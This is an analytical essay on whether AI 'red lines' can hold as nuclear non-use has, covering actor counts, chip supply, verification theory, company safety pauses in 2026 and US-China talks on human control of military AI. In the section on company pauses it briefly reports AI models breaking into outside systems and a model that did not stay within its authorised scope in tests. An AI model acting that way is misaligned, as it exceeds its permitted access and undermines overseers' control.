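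The line against nuclear use did not become vaguer as the number of nuclear states rose. Many more states can make poison gas than nuclear weapons, and so can a well-funded group. The rule against using gas is about as simple as the rule against using nuclear weapons, but Iraq broke it in the 1980s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo broke it in 1995 by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and Syria broke it in the 2010s. Having more actors seems to make violations more frequent without making the line much harder to see.

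### Counting AI developers

Actors in AI are harder to count, because the number depends on what a developer must be able to do. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by June 2025, and the total must be considerably higher now, but one company may have built several of them. Far fewer companies can build one of the best models at any given time. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a handful in China, such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

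The number of developers also understates how many people can use what they build. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up with the American bomb, with the help of spies. If a company crosses a capability threshold in January, anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model might have the same capability by May. But the lag in a particular dangerous skill may be shorter or longer than the lag in general ability.

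The supply of chips is much more concentrated. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the chips' finest details. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. If we count chipmakers or leading states instead of developers, the number is therefore as small as the nuclear one.

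The United States already uses this concentration against China, which gives China a reason to make its own advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to such chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can get under licence, because China was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the supply will stay concentrated for a while.

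Companies also have a commercial reason to go up to a limit. Klyman and Piliero complain of Nvidia's "repeated circumvention" of export controls. In 2022 the United States restricted powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China a version that exchanged data at 400. The chip was legal, and the United States had to rewrite the rule a year later.

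### Nine actors or fifty

The number of actors could greatly affect whether a line holds. Suppose each actor has a 2% chance of crossing it in any year, whatever the others do. Over ten years, nine actors have 90 yearly chances to cross, so the probability that none does is 0.98<sup>90</sup>, or about 16%. With fifty actors, it is 0.98<sup>500</sup>, or about 1 in 24,000.

The next table gives the chance of at least one crossing in ten years, for three different levels of risk:

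| Yearly chance for each actor | Two actors | Nine actors | Fifty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 36% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 39% |

For nuclear weapons, a 2% annual risk of use per state is almost certainly too high. Today's nine nuclear states have had their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, counting India from 1998, and none has used one in war since Nagasaki. At 2% a year, the chance of that record would again be about 1 in 24,000. Even at 0.6% a year, it would be about 5%, so the average risk was probably lower than that, unless the world has been very lucky.

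Fifty AI developers would accumulate the same 500 years between them in a decade. For an even chance that none crossed the line in that time, each would have to be as restrained as the nuclear states, keeping its yearly risk of crossing down to about 0.14%. The public would find out within ten years whether they were that restrained.

These figures assume that the actors don't affect one another, which is unrealistic for nuclear states. Fear of retaliation makes each state less likely to fire first, but once one has fired, its victim becomes far more likely to fire too. A crisis can also endanger two states at once, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962.

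AI developers hire each other's staff, read the same papers and buy the same chips, so a method that takes one of them across a capability threshold may soon take others across. A company that sees a rival profit from crossing a line has a reason to follow. But a frightening incident can make several companies more careful at once.

If developers tend to cross together, the chance of at least one crossing is lower than the table suggests. In the extreme case, all fifty cross in the same year or none does, and a 2% yearly risk adds up to 18% over ten years, the same as for a single developer. But a tradition that might survive one violator whom everyone else condemns would hardly survive all fifty crossing at once.

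The number of rivals may also change how each company behaves. A company with one competitor can hope that the competitor will match its restraint, while a company with 49 may assume that at least one will cross the line anyway and see little point in holding back.

### Telling a weapon from a product

Governments have limited some military technologies and failed to limit others. To explain why, *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, compares 24 technologies, from early firearms to drones. Some changed so much over time that their early and late periods count as separate cases, which brings the total to 29. The paper sorts these cases by two characteristics.

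One factor is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. This depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions come from different factories, where people deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. If the two uses look alike, governments need closer inspections to detect cheating.

The other is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A technology that is cheap to reproduce tends to spread into more uses. Inspections then become riskier for the country that allows them, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many other weapons and products.

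| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", because governments there need close inspections but cannot afford to allow them.

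Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the main rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. Later the missiles moved into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept their conspicuous launch pads. In the 1970s the two governments were able to limit missiles without on-site inspections.

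Military and civilian uses of space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and their purpose was fairly easy to identify. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the American and Soviet armed forces both depended on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify, and that inspections might reveal too much. The end of détente in 1979 could also explain why repeated talks failed, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the talks had already stalled over the Space Shuttle, which Moscow wanted to count as a weapon.

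The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, which conflicts with the hard line that Klyman and Piliero see between civil and military nuclear work. A US intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Governments accepted inspectors because someone who visits a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but did not mention any risk to other secrets.

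Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and an inspector who studied the code closely enough to tell them apart might learn about a country's other weapons or its companies' products. They suggest that governments limit what others do with AI instead of what they possess. But a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

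Their dead zone contains five cases, not all of which are strong evidence. No government seems to have strongly wanted a treaty against motor vehicles, so its absence proves little. Governments did agree to a treaty on biological weapons, though without any way to verify it. The theory also applies mainly to rules that forbid military uses and permit civilian ones. Inspectors would not need to distinguish military from civilian uses to enforce a ban on all training runs above a certain size. But governments would also have to give up the civilian benefits, and inspections could still reveal secrets.

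The nuclear threshold supports the advice to regulate behaviour, because nobody has to inspect a reactor to see whether a government has crossed it.

### When companies reached their own lines

AI companies have drawn many of the existing lines themselves, so their behaviour in 2026 is some evidence of whether private actors can sustain one. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

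The change is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it also shows why a line that a company draws for itself is weak under competition. If two companies are level and both follow Anthropic's new rule, neither will pause. This resembles the problem Hoffman and colleagues described, in which nobody wants to impose sanctions alone.

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so it suspended any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is the closest example of a company stopping at its own line, but OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. It also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned run on hold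 until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, and the company suspended external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September OpenAI announced a much broader pause, saying it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal.

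These decisions presumably cost OpenAI money, which makes them better evidence of restraint than a promise. They also show that a commercial company can stop when something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop at a line they announced in advance, because most of the pauses followed an incident or a worrying test. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, so a rival could not tell what it would do next time.

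On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Coordinating the pace was harder. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. American companies that agreed to limit their output might also break competition law, so they would probably need the government's help.

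The government did bring the companies together on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord covers most of the leading American developers and the main designer of their chips, but its terms concern how companies supervise themselves, and no Chinese company signed.

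### Two governments in place of fifty companies

Two governments might be enough to uphold a line in AI, even if fifty companies could cross it. The United States and China could each enforce the same rule on their own companies, just as each side in the Cold War controlled its own armed forces. Klyman and Piliero cite the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent, because it makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

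This would not reduce the number of companies that might cross the line, but it could change how a rival government responds. If a government promptly punished one of its own companies, the rival could treat the breach as a crime instead of the end of the bargain. The rival would have to believe that the government had not secretly approved the breach, which is easier to doubt about a company than about a nuclear missile.

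The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Soon afterwards Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to hold another exchange and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

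On 10 November Bessent set out his hopes for the talks. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to share ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

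Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. It does not mention new rules or a formal session of the dialogue. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody gave details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

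Bessent described a more specific agreement in a television interview on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. This is broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House published the Lima sentence, while no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

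In the same interview, Bessent also gave a narrower version, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A rule covering every military decision is all-or-nothing, but it would be very hard to apply to systems that make thousands of small choices a minute. The narrower rule depends on matters of degree. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

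The agreement had only two parties, Washington and Beijing, and both wanted to keep humans in charge. Even so, Washington could decide that a drone strike on a single ship is too small to count, without knowing whether Beijing used the same threshold.
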